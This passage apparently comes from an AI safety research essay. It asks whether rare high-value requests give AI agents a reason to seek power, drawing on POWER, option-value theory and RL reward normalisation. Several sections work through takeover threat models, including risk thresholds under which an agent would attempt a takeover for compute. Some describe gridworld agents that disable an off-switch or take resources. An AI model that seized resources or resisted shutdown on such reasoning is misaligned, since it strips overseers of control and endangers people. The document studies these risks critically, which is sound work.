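The ratio of 53 depends heavily on how hard resources are to get. If the delay subtracted 1.1 points instead of 2, the ordinary request would lose only 0.1 points overall, and with equal weights an ambitious share of about 0.19% would be enough, a tenth of the earlier figure. If the delay subtracted 3 points, the required share would double to 3.7%. A defender of the reply can therefore argue either that ambitious requests matter more or that capable agents can acquire resources with very little delay.

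### How concentrated value can be

Requests probably come in more than two sizes. The usual model for a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of requests worth more than x is proportional to 1/x^α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, one request in a thousand is worth at least 100 times the minimum.

When α is above 1, the most valuable fraction p of requests holds this share of the total value:

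p^(1 − 1/α)

To derive the formula, let the least valuable request be worth 1. The top fraction p begins at a value of p^(−1/α). In a Pareto distribution, the average value above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. We multiply that average by p to get the top fraction's contribution, then divide by the average over all requests, which is α/(α − 1). The α/(α − 1) factors cancel, leaving p^(1 − 1/α).

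| Most valuable requests | Share of value, α = 3 | Share of value, α = 1.5 | Share of value, α = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 34% | 58% | 80% |
| Top 1% | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| Top 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| Top one in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 15% |

The last column corresponds to the familiar rule that 20% of cases account for 80% of the total. Use of the office agent LobsterAI is slightly more concentrated than that, but the company measured computing power per user, which is weak evidence about the value of single requests.

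A heavy tail also makes the average hard to estimate. With α at 1.16, the top one in a million requests account for 15% of the value, and a random sample of a million requests has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Two analysts with equally large samples could get quite different averages because only one drew a very valuable request.

At an α of 1 or below, the average is infinite. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for distributions with bounded rewards, which guarantees that the average exists, so anyone who uses POWER with such a tail has to cap the value of a request. The cap then affects the result. With α at 1 and a cap of a million times the minimum, each tenfold range of value contributes a sixth of the total. The highest range, which starts at 100,000 times the minimum, contains only about nine requests in a million. Raising the cap to a billion times the minimum increases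 the average by half, though it affects only about one request in a million.

### Choosing a scale

The Pareto calculation assumes that success on one request can be worth thousands of times as much as success on another. If we instead score every request from 0 to 1, rare requests lose most of their influence. Turner and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.4 that a state's POWER can't exceed the average, over all goals, of the highest reward each goal assigns to any state. With scores between 0 and 1, POWER can't exceed 1, and a better position can't add more than 1 to the score on any request. If ambitious requests make up a share ε of the total, they therefore add at most ε to the gap in POWER between two positions. If they are one in ten thousand, they add at most 0.0001, even if extra resources turn certain failure into certain success.

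The bound limits the size of the gap but doesn't determine which position is better on average. If extra resources make no difference to ordinary requests, a gap of 0.0001 is enough to make the richer position better on average. But if ordinary requests lose more than about ε on average, the ambitious ones can't offset the loss.

A defender can avoid the bound by scoring ambitious requests from 0 to 100, or from 0 to a million. We can't judge from an agent's behaviour whether this is justified, because rescaling a goal's rewards changes its weight in POWER but not its best policy. The claim that ambitious requests dominate the average therefore depends on a choice of scale that needs its own justification.

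The choices a single user would make between requests can supply the scale for comparing how much those requests matter to that user. Suppose a user would give up a guaranteed translation for a 1% chance of success on a research project, but not for any smaller chance. Success on the project then counts 100 times as much as the translation for that user. This method doesn't work across users, because another person might accept the same trade but care ten times as much about both results, and neither person's choices would reveal the difference.

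Scoring every request from 0 to 1 isn't neutral either, because someone has to decide what the ends of the scale mean. If 0 means the request failed and 1 means it succeeded, all requests count equally. If 0 means the worst possible outcome for the user and 1 means the best, translating an email might move the score by a billionth and curing an illness by a tenth. The cure then counts 100 million times as much as the translation, even though both scores stay between 0 and 1.

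The answer depends heavily on the choice of scale, as the table shows for three candidates. Suppose the ordinary request saves ten minutes of work and the user would pay 50 cents for it. The ambitious request saves 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and its user would pay $200,000. The table uses the chances of success from the budget example.

| Scale | Stakes weight of the ambitious request | Ambitious share needed for the large budget to win |
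|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 1 | 1 in 54 |
| Time saved | 12,000 | About 1 in 640,000 |
| Willingness to pay | 400,000 | About 1 in 21 million |

Willingness to pay is a natural scale for a company that wants to know which requests bring in the most money. It is a flawed measure of what matters to people, because rich users can pay more for everything. A wealthy host's request for a better seating plan could outweigh a poor patient's question about a tumour. Using this scale also weakens the argument that the agent would need to acquire resources itself, because someone willing to pay $200,000 for a result can often pay for the computing.

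Time saved counts everyone's hours equally, but it measures the labour that a request replaces, which can be very different from the value of the result. For example, a novel that nobody reads can take a year to write. The scale also doesn't work for tasks that nobody could otherwise have done, because there is no human working time to compare with.

Weighting every request equally is right for estimating how often users get what they asked for, and grading every training task from 0 to 1 also produces equal weighting. But it gives a spelling correction the same importance as a cure for cancer, and a job counts for more when people split it across more messages.

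Similar problems arise in mathematics. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, argues that measuring AI's recent advances requires some notion of how important different problems are, because otherwise a famous conjecture counts the same as an obscure puzzle. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recounts that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026, a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By a simple count, that proof was one result in 707. Almost all mathematicians would give it more weight than that, but they would probably disagree about whether it should count 10 times as much as a typical result or 10,000 times.

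The claim that rare requests account for most of the value is easiest to defend when a single person or firm makes all the requests and can trade one off against another, and much harder to defend when the requests come from a billion users who share only the product.

### Important requests that need few resources

Even a correct scale would not settle the matter, because a request can be very important without needing many resources. Let w be a request's stakes weight and g its gain from extra resources, which is negative if the delay costs more than the resources add. Then

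average of (w × g) = (average of w) × (average of g) + covariance of w and g

The covariance is positive if high-stakes requests tend to gain more from resources than low-stakes ones. If stakes and gains are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and even very heavy-tailed stakes can't change which policy is better on average. In the budget example, suppose 1% of ordinary requests and 1% of ambitious requests count 100 times as much as the rest. The large budget is still better on average only if more than 1.85% of requests are ambitious.

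High stakes can also favour starting at once. Suppose a parent asks whether the mushroom their child has just eaten is poisonous. A capable assistant can probably answer in seconds, and delaying to acquire a bigger budget could be disastrous. Suppose also that five in every thousand requests are of this kind, and that each counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one. The delay lowers their chance of success by 20 percentage points and the large budget adds only 1, so together they lose 95 in the earlier table's units. The one ambitious request still gains 53, and the other 994 requests lose about 10. The small budget now does better by about 52, even though the ambitious request still has a weight of 100.

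Some requests also need enormous resources but matter very little. A hobbyist might ask for as many digits of pi as possible, which could use any number of computers. The reply to the critics depends on a substantial group of requests that are important and also need enormous resources. Curing a disease probably qualifies, since it may require laboratories, trials and a lot of money. For many other important requests, we would have to find out how much the resources help.

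### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In the best-known example in this literature, Minsky's agent turns the planet into computing hardware to prove a conjecture, which Turner and colleagues note is the Riemann hypothesis. The example combines high stakes with an apparently unlimited need for resources. In Bostrom's version and in the LessWrong wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the agent seizes all the matter in the solar system.

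Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and it very tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

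*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) lists 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the proof, along with a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages that Alpöge chose not to publish. The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing he used. Grey Enlightenment's anonymous post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) reports spending $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extra usage for a much smaller mathematical project, and guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. At the same prices, that would be at least $1.3 million.

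Better figures exist for a comparable achievement. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the programmer Simon Willison, this took about 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. Across all the problems they attempted, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, which he prices at $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million.

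Even if the Riemann proof had cost ten times as much, the total of $65 million would be less than a millionth of the world economy's annual output. Minsky's agent would have destroyed the planet for a job that needed a tiny fraction of its resources. The minimum may be even lower, since Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has also been working on a different proof without AI. He has a 940-page manuscript, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

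An agent given the task a few months earlier couldn't have known any of this. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and Claude, when asked, put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Suppose an agent took that figure as its chance of success with the resources it had, and believed that using the planet's matter would make success certain. If it cared only about the proof, then under the earlier rule for gambles it would have accepted any risk of disaster below 99.95%. That would have been a bad mistake, because the agent had underestimated what a much smaller effort could do.

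An agent can correct that kind of mistake by trying with a small budget first, which is roughly what happened. In August 2026, a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. According to Anthropic, the attempt did improve a related result, raising the proven share of the function's relevant zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The successful effort began less than two months later.

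The two attempts probably differed in more than the amount of computing. Alpöge's timeline starts with a mathematical announcement by OpenAI, and he says he guided Claude to a promising setting before it went far beyond him. If an agent had responded to the August failure by seizing more hardware, that hardware might have helped it less than one new idea and a conversation with a specialist.

Once the proof existed, extra resources could add almost nothing. Bostrom's paperclip agent could always make one more check, but here several independent programs have already checked every step, and two of them have been formally proven never to accept an invalid proof. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from end to end, so a request to explain it could still absorb a lot of work.

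The case supports part of the reply. The request was ambitious by any ordinary standard, and a large computing budget very probably made the difference between success and failure. But the agent didn't have to take that budget from anyone, because Anthropic already had the computers and an employee chose to use them for this. One success doesn't show that the next problem can be solved with the same budget. People are also more likely to hear about the problems AI has solved than about those that would need far more computing.

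The power-seeking conclusion depends on how much an agent could gain from having more resources than its owner is willing to provide. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of finding a proof with its owner's data centres and would have a 70% chance with every computer on Earth. Even if it cared only about the proof, it should attempt a takeover only if the risk of losing everything was below about 14%. If its chance with the data centres were 5% instead, it should accept a risk of up to about 93%.

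## Who averages over requests: the forecaster, the agent or the training process?

Whether rare ambitious requests outweigh common ordinary ones depends on whether a forecaster, an agent or a training process is averaging over them. A forecaster who doesn't know what goal an agent will have must average over the possible goals. An agent that has read its request doesn't need to average, but one that must prepare before the request arrives does. A training process adds up the effects of every task it includes, and those tasks may differ greatly from what users ask for. A log of user requests can therefore be good evidence for a forecaster even if it is weak evidence about a trained model.

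### Forecasting an agent whose goal is unknown

Turner and colleagues introduce optimality probability from the forecaster's point of view. Their goal distribution can represent a forecaster's prior beliefs about the agent's reward function. The forecaster may know where developers will deploy a system but not its exact reward function, or may be reasoning about future agents whose details nobody knows yet. In both cases the agent has one goal, and the distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty about it.

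A forecaster worried about power-seeking needs to know how probable each goal is and how much harm an agent with that goal would do by seeking power. If P(R) is the probability of goal R and H(R) is that harm, then

expected harm = Σ P(R) × H(R)

H(R) is zero for goals that give the agent no reason to seek power. For other goals, its value has to reflect the chance that a real agent wouldn't act on that reason, or would try and fail.

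This sum resembles the average in POWER but uses different weights. POWER weights a goal by the reward at stake, which in the dispute over requests usually means the value to the user. Suppose that in every million requests, one asks for a cure for a disease and ten ask for as many digits of pi as possible. Suppose also that the cure is worth a million times as much to its user as the digits are to theirs, and that an agent given either request would seize the same data centre. The cure makes up nearly all of the value in the average, but the requests for pi make up ten elevenths of the expected harm.

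A forecaster can therefore conclude little from the reply that ambitious requests carry most of the expected value without also assuming that harm tends to rise with value. That assumption may be partly true, since people with valuable projects have more reason to give an agent money and broad permissions, but they also have more reason to watch what it does.

### Rare requests at high volume

A forecaster also has to multiply a request's probability by the number of requests, because rarity alone doesn't make a case negligible. In mid-2025, ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day, which UNU works out as roughly 29,000 a second. At that rate, a one-in-a-million request arrives 2,500 times a day, or over 900,000 times a year, and even a one-in-a-billion request arrives two or three times a day.

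Suppose each one-in-a-million request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a serious incident. The expected number of incidents is about 0.9 a year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one incident in a year is about 60%.

Independence is a poor assumption when the same model handles all the requests. Suppose instead that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a flaw that makes every such request go wrong. The expected number of incidents is still about 0.9 a year, but the chance of any incident is only one in a million, and if the flaw exists, there are 2,500 incidents on the first day.

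High volume makes a flaw like that easier to find. If monitoring catches only one incident in a hundred, it has about a one in 80 billion chance of missing all 2,500. This helps only if the early incidents are small enough to recover from, and it doesn't help with a request that arrives once a year.

The volume argument is also limited, because more requests raise the forecaster's total without giving any single agent a stronger reason to seek power. Volume multiplies ordinary requests as well as ambitious ones. If gathering resources hurts ordinary requests more on average than it helps ambitious ones, having a thousand times as many of both doesn't change the comparison. The figure of 2,500 a day also overstates how often a system could act, since it counts chatbot messages rather than agent runs, and about half of chatbot messages ask for information or advice.

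### An agent that has read its request

An agent that is translating an email and cares only about the translation compares its options under one reward function, so other people's requests don't matter to it. A position may have high POWER because it would be useful for curing diseases, but that gives the translating agent no reason to seek it.

In the budget example, with one ambitious request in a thousand and a stakes weight of 100, always acquiring the large budget beat never acquiring it by 43.01 units. An agent that reads each request first can do better than either fixed policy by acquiring the budget only for the ambitious request and starting the other 999 immediately. It gains the full 53 units over never acquiring, with no loss on the other requests, and doesn't acquire extra resources for 99.9% of requests.

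For this agent, the critics are right about the ordinary requests and the defenders may be right about the ambitious one. The disagreement now depends on how much the particular request would benefit from more resources and how hard they are to get, rather than on an average over requests.

Reading the request doesn't always remove the uncertainty. "Sort out my finances" could mean labelling a folder of receipts or renegotiating a mortgage. If the agent can't tell which, it has to average over what this user might mean, which is a much narrower distribution than all users' requests. It can also ask the user, which is often easier than preparing for both.

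### Preparing before the request arrives

An agent that must choose its tools before it knows the request has to average over possible requests. Economists study this problem as flexibility, or option value. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considers someone who first chooses a set of opportunities and later chooses one thing from it, as a diner chooses a restaurant before a dish. Someone with a preference for flexibility regards every set as at least as good as any of its subsets, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. That strict preference would be odd in a diner who already knew what to order. Kreps proves that a person with such preferences chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes.

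In a model of this kind, the value of a set A is

value(A) = Σ p(k) × (the highest utility that anything in A has under taste k)

where p(k) is the probability of taste k. POWER has the same structure, with goals in place of tastes. For an agent that will receive its goal later, POWER is therefore more than an observer's summary. With the right probabilities and stakes weights, it measures what the agent's position is worth to the agent itself.

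*A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three actions and two possible states of the world. We can read the payoffs as those of three toolkits under two kinds of request.

| Toolkit | Success on a data request | Success on a design request |
|---|---|---|
| Data tools | 1 | 0 |
| Design tools | 0 | 1 |
| General tools | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Suppose the two kinds of request are equally likely. An agent that can keep only one toolkit should take the general tools, which give an average success of 3/4. An agent that can keep all three until it has read the request succeeds every time, so keeping them all raises average success by 1/4.

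The value of the extra toolkits depends on what the agent will learn before it has to pick one. If it learns nothing, it uses the general tools anyway and the others are worthless. A hint that makes one kind of request 90% likely raises the agent's chance of success to 0.9, so the extra toolkits are worth 0.15. With a 70% hint, a specialised toolkit would succeed only 70% of the time, and the agent does better with the general one. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) relates the value of flexibility more generally to how much information an agent expects to receive, with applications to holding liquid assets and delaying irreversible investments.

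Clustered requests usually lower the value of flexibility. If 90% of requests concern data and the agent always reads the request before choosing, the data tools alone succeed 90% of the time, and having all three toolkits adds only 10 percentage points. If 99% of requests concern data, it adds 1 point. An agent whose users nearly all want the same few things has little reason to keep tools for anything else. Nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages fall into three groups of topics, but topics are only a rough guide to the tools an agent needs, because two requests about data can need very different ones.

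More varied needs don't always make flexibility more valuable. In the toolkit example, the value of keeping everything stays at 0.25 when requests shift from an even split to 75% data requests, because the general tools are still as good as any other single choice. More variety can even lower that value. If a fifth of requests are of a new kind that none of the toolkits can handle, and the rest split evenly, the general tools succeed on 60% of requests and the full collection on 80%, so the value falls to 0.2. Santiago and Vakili, who study flexibility in projects, also find that greater variability raises the value of flexibility in some cases and lowers it in others.

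Dillenberger and colleagues show that one person values flexibility more than another, whatever the options, exactly when the beliefs the first expects to hold at the time of choice have the same average as the second's but are more spread out. People who start with different beliefs about what is likely can't be ranked this way. A consumer chatbot and a company's programming agent differ in their average requests as well as in how much their requests vary, so knowing that one has more varied users doesn't tell us which should keep more options open.

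Dillenberger and colleagues also reason in the opposite direction, inferring what people expect to learn from how much they value flexibility. In their example, a company offers an employee either stock that can't be sold for a period or unrestricted stock. An employee who expects only public news should value the two about equally, after allowing for surprise announcements. One who values the unrestricted stock much more may be expecting inside information. A forecaster could apply similar reasoning to an AI agent. If an agent that has only emails to translate gives something up to keep a hundred idle servers, it may expect other work or have another goal. It might also be keeping spares in case of breakdowns, so the forecaster needs a good estimate of how many servers translation requires.

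### General resources and the value of asking

Money and computing power resemble the general tools in that they help somewhat with almost any request. Having them can weaken an agent's reason to find out what the user wants. With only the two specialised toolkits and an even split of requests, an agent that guesses succeeds half the time and one that asks always succeeds, so asking is worth 0.5. Adding the general tools halves this to 0.25. A question whose answer would leave the agent only 70% sure of the kind of request is worth 0.2 without the general tools and nothing with them.

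Whitmeyer (2022) proves in *Making Information More Valuable* that a new action makes every kind of information at least as valuable as before only if it takes over from at most one of the existing actions. In his example, a doctor treating an injured hand can put it in a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, meets the condition. Adding a mild programme of exercises doesn't, because it takes over from doing nothing in some cases and from the cast in others, and the doctor may then have no use for a small piece of evidence. By the same reasoning, an agent with a very large all-purpose budget could have less reason to check with its user than one with a narrower set of tools.

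Whitmeyer also shows that multiplying all payoffs by a number above 1 makes information more valuable. High stakes therefore strengthen the case for asking as well as for preparing. An agent preparing for a request that might be worth $200,000 should often first find out whether that request is coming.

*A Measure of Decision Flexibility* (Shachter and Mandelbaum, 2013) distinguishes plans that work tolerably well whatever happens from plans that let the decision-maker react to new information. The general toolkit is a plan of the first kind, and keeping all three is a plan of the second. The paper also suggests magnifying the uncertainty in a model to allow for uncertainty the model leaves out. This would suit an agent that plans from a log of past requests, since such logs can miss the rarest ones. But magnifying uncertainty favours plans with steady results, and a modest set of general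 tools can give steadier results than trying to gather everything that might be useful.

### When one preparation serves many requests

An agent gains little by preparing in advance if it can get what it needs as soon as it knows the request. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, an agent can gain at most 0.01 by already being in the better state. If it can rent a server within seconds of reading a request, and return it just as easily, it has almost no reason to hoard servers, because option value comes from things that are slow to get or hard to get back.

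Preparation also has an advantage that doesn't depend on varied requests, because the agent only has to prepare once. In the budget example, acquiring the large budget raised the success of an ordinary request from 0.98 to 0.99 but lost 0.02 to delay. If the delay affects only the first request and the budget remains available, the agent recovers the loss after two requests and is ahead after the third. The critics' argument that resources aren't worth acquiring for an ordinary request assumes that the agent has to acquire them again each time.

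In the earlier example of repeated doublings, each doubling halved the chance of failure but took 0.4 points from the agent, so the best budget for one request was four times the original. If the same budget serves 1,000 such requests, each doubling takes only 0.0004 points per request, and the agent should stop after twelve doublings, at 4,096 times the original budget. The best budget grows roughly in proportion to the number of requests the agent expects.

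That figure favours the power-seeking conclusion, because later doublings are usually harder than earlier ones and many resources wear out or get used up. Still, many ordinary requests together can justify very large resources, which is why companies that serve billions of them build data centres. For an agent, the justification depends on whether it expects to handle those requests itself and whether anything it acquires will still be there for the next one.

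### Which systems keep what they acquire

Several widely used agents start each task on a new machine. *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex Cloud creates a container, an isolated working environment, for each task. A setup script with full internet access first installs what the project needs. The agent then works offline unless the user has allowed internet access. The system may reuse a saved copy of the prepared container, but this mainly preserves the setup that someone chose beforehand.

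Claude Code's cloud sessions work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each session gets a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the user's code. The user or an administrator chooses how much internet access to allow, from none to any site, and the default allows only an approved list. The agent can push changes only to the branch it is working on. Software it installs doesn't normally carry over to the next session, but anything saved in the code repository does.

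In these systems, people do the averaging. A team that expects many of its tasks to need a database writes a setup script that installs one before any agent receives a request. The agent benefits without having to decide on this preparation. It has little reason to gather resources for future users, because it won't still have those resources when the users arrive. It may still have reason to gather more for the current job.

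OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, can install a tool for one request and use it for hundreds of later ones. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that have their own files and memory, install tools they need, and keep running when nobody is talking to them. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that messages from a user's colleagues and other outside events can also set an agent to work.

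OpenClaw also runs without a new request. Its *Heartbeat* documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some login methods, so an agent may run 48 times a day. The default instruction is to follow a checklist if there is one and not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier conversations. The system skips the run if the checklist file exists but is effectively empty. Users can write a broader instruction or ask the agent to update the checklist. An instruction such as "prepare for whatever I might need next week" would make the agent average over future requests, as the option-value argument supposes.

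### How training adds up tasks

Training creates a different kind of average. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each attempt determines how the model's parameters change, and because the same parameters serve all the tasks, the adjustments add up. For a simple algorithm, the average adjustment is

update = Σ d(i) × s(i) × G(i)

Here d(i) is the share of task i in the training mix, s(i) is the scale of its rewards, and G(i) is the adjustment that would most directly improve success on that task if success earned a reward of 1. Share and scale enter the formula in the same way, so multiplying a task's rewards by 100 has, on average, the same effect as including it 100 times.

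Suppose a very simple model has a single tendency to acquire the large budget first, which it applies to every task. The training mix contains 999 ordinary tasks for each ambitious one. The calculation is the same as in the earlier comparison of stakes weights, but here the training process carries it out. Training discourages acquisition if the reward scales are equal, but encourages it, even on ordinary tasks, if success on the ambitious task earns 100 times as much reward.

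A language model can tell a translation from a research project, so with enough training on each, it can learn to start translations at once but seek a larger budget for research. Training on one task affects behavior on another only where the model treats them alike, perhaps because it hasn't yet learned the difference or because a new request resembles several old ones. The average over the training mix matters most for requests unlike anything in it. Krakovna and Kramár's theorem concerns similar situations, but it counts the goals compatible with training and doesn't depend on how heavily each task is weighted.

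### Removing the scale of rewards

Engineers ran into the problem of reward scale in Atari games, where one game awards single points and another thousands. DQN, the early Atari-playing algorithm, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. This stopped high-scoring games from producing enormous updates, but it also changed the goal within a game. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping both earned 1.

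PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, rescales returns instead of clipping rewards, so a ghost is still worth at least 20 pellets. It subtracts a running estimate of the average return and divides by a running estimate of the spread. Whenever these estimates change, it adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions the same in the game's original points. A later version kept separate estimates for each game, which let one agent learn 57 games without the high-scoring ones dominating.

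Many developers of language models now use a simpler method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If success earns 1,000 instead, the scores stay the same because the average and standard deviation are also 1,000 times larger.

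This removes the weighting by stakes. Under GRPO, setting the reward for curing cancer a million times higher than the reward for correcting spelling doesn't give the cancer task any more influence relative to the spelling task. To give it more influence, the developer has to include more tasks like it or weight them separately.

Normalisation also shrinks the gain from acquisition relative to the loss in the budget example. Suppose the model tries each option equally often and makes large groups of attempts. The standard deviation is about 0.16 for the ordinary task and 0.46 for the ambitious one, so normalisation changes the ordinary loss from 0.01 to about 0.064 and the ambitious gain from 0.53 to about 1.14. The gain is then about 18 times the loss, down from 53 times. About one in 19 tasks would have to be ambitious for training to favour acquisition, compared with one in 54 under equal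 weights without normalisation.

Success rates also matter because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. The table assumes groups of 16 attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails. The middle columns give the average absolute value of an attempt's score.

| Model's success rate on the task | Average score after subtracting the mean only | Average score under GRPO | Groups that teach nothing |
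|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 72% |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.97 | Almost none |
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.31 | 44% |

Tasks of middling difficulty have the most influence under either method, but dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to very easy and very hard tasks. Zichen Liu and colleagues regarded this as a bias and in 2025 proposed Dr. GRPO, a revision that omits the division. Without the division, the scale of rewards matters again, so a task that gives a reward of 1,000 for success would count 1,000 times as much as one that gives 1. The reward scale makes no difference when every task gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as is common in mathematics.

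DAPO, another revision from 2025, by Qiying Yu and colleagues, discards groups that provide no training signal and samples replacements. This doesn't change the relative influence of the tasks, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. But the effective mix of tasks, counted by the remaining groups, can differ substantially from the nominal mix. If 90% of tasks have a 98% success rate and 10% have a 50% success rate, the harder tasks supply about 29% of the remaining groups.

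The weight given to long answers also matters. GRPO originally averaged over the tokens in each answer, so a 500-token translation and a 50,000-token programming job would have the same total weight. DAPO gives every token equal weight. If a developer applies that rule across a batch of mixed tasks, the programming job has 100 times the total weight of the translation. The choice is similar to counting either requests or tool calls in usage data, but in training it affects what the model learns.

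Like clipping, normalisation can change the goal of a single task. Suppose an agent earns 1 for success and loses 0.01 for heavy spending. Adding the two before normalising preserves their proportions, but normalising them separately gives both the same spread. Spending then counts as much as success unless the developer restores the original weights. An agent trained the second way would spend far less than one trained the first way from the same rewards.

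### Training mixes and user requests

Public evidence suggests that recent training leans towards harder work than most users request, though this evidence comes mainly from developers that release their models openly. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes a training stage with about 600,000 examples of reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, and about 200,000 of other work, including writing, factual questions and translation. Consumers, by contrast, use ChatGPT mostly for writing, guidance and information.

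Longer tasks have since become more prominent. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported building over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to train agents to search, write code and use other tools. These numbers don't show what share of the whole training mix was agent tasks, or how much each task affected the model. The companies with the most users generally keep the proportions of their training mixes private, so outsiders can't directly compare what people ask ChatGPT or Claude with what those models trained on.

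The tasks used in training probably differ from what users request. A model that already translates emails correctly 98% of the time learns little from translating more of them, and developers need tasks whose results a program can grade. They therefore have reason to train more on difficult problems with checkable answers than on everyday advice.

That is quite different from a mix dominated by ambitious requests. A competition problem in mathematics can be very hard but require only time to think, so rewarding success on it doesn't reward gathering money or permissions. The requests that the defenders have most in mind, such as curing a disease, are nearly absent from this kind of training because the model would fail every attempt or nobody could grade the result for years. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, they have no effect on the model, however valuable a success would have been.

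## What happens in experiments that change the goals?

In small simulated worlds, researchers can set the goal distribution exactly, and changing it changes what an agent does. There is less evidence from language models, because most experiments on them keep the task fixed and change something around it, such as the permissions or the wording. In those experiments, agents overreach mainly when the approved way of doing the task doesn't work.

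### Keeping future tasks possible

A robot that gets its whole reward for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid the vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, addressed this by giving the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do an unknown second task afterwards. In state s, the extra reward is proportional to

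Σ F(i) × V(i, s)

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and V(i, s) is the optimal value of s for that task. This is almost the same average as POWER. Each future task was to reach one particular state of the world, and all states were equally likely to be the target, so the distribution was about as far from a list of real requests as it could be.

The tests used gridworlds, which are simple worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. In two others, the quickest route breaks a vase or gets a box permanently stuck in a corner. In a fourth, the agent collects two coins and can get two boxes stuck on the way. An older method rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state, which is equivalent to using a distribution with only one future task. The table therefore compares a very narrow distribution with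 a very broad one by the average number of unwanted effects per attempt.

| Possible future tasks | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box wedged | Boxes wedged while collecting coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reaching any state, all equally likely | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, without tasks that doing nothing would rule out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

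The narrow distribution fails whenever the job makes returning to the start impossible, because the agent then has nothing left to protect. The broad one leads the agent to protect the vase and the boxes, but also to take the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it, because some future tasks would need the sushi. This is power-seeking on a very small scale, caused by the breadth of the distribution.

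Krakovna and colleagues removed the problem with a filter, shown in the last row, and kept the uniform distribution. Their appendix shows that a different distribution could also have worked. Consider a simplified version with one future task that needs the sushi intact and one that needs it eaten. If the agent saves the sushi, both tasks remain possible, though the second is a step further away. If it does nothing, only the second remains. Saving the sushi is better when

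F(intact) > (1 − γ) × F(eaten)

With γ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first. The ratio might well be that high in a realistic distribution, since few people want a stranger's lunch. But a more patient agent, with γ at 0.9999, would interfere unless the ratio was at least 10,000. The paper leaves the choice of distribution to later work and suggests learning it from human feedback.

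### Random goals as a restraint

Turner instead used random goals to penalise an agent for gaining or losing power. His method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a main task and a set of auxiliary goals. At each step, it compares how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal after acting and after doing nothing. Any difference, up or down, reduces the agent's reward.

The auxiliary goals assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, so they were unrelated to vases, workers or anything else a designer might want to protect. The version that planned ahead still avoided the unwanted effect in all five test worlds, while an ordinary learning agent wedged a crate in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. Turner had expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one resembled what the designer wanted, unless most goals benefited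 from the same things. A version that learned by trial and error needed only five.

The off-switch test also shows what behaviour random goals favour. When the penalty covered only losses, the agent disabled the switch, because staying on improved its prospects for the auxiliary goals. When the penalty also covered gains, the agent accepted shutdown and left its main task unfinished. Neither result shows what behaviour realistic goals would favour, because some users do ask for a shutdown, whereas the agent could achieve nothing further on any auxiliary goal once it was off.

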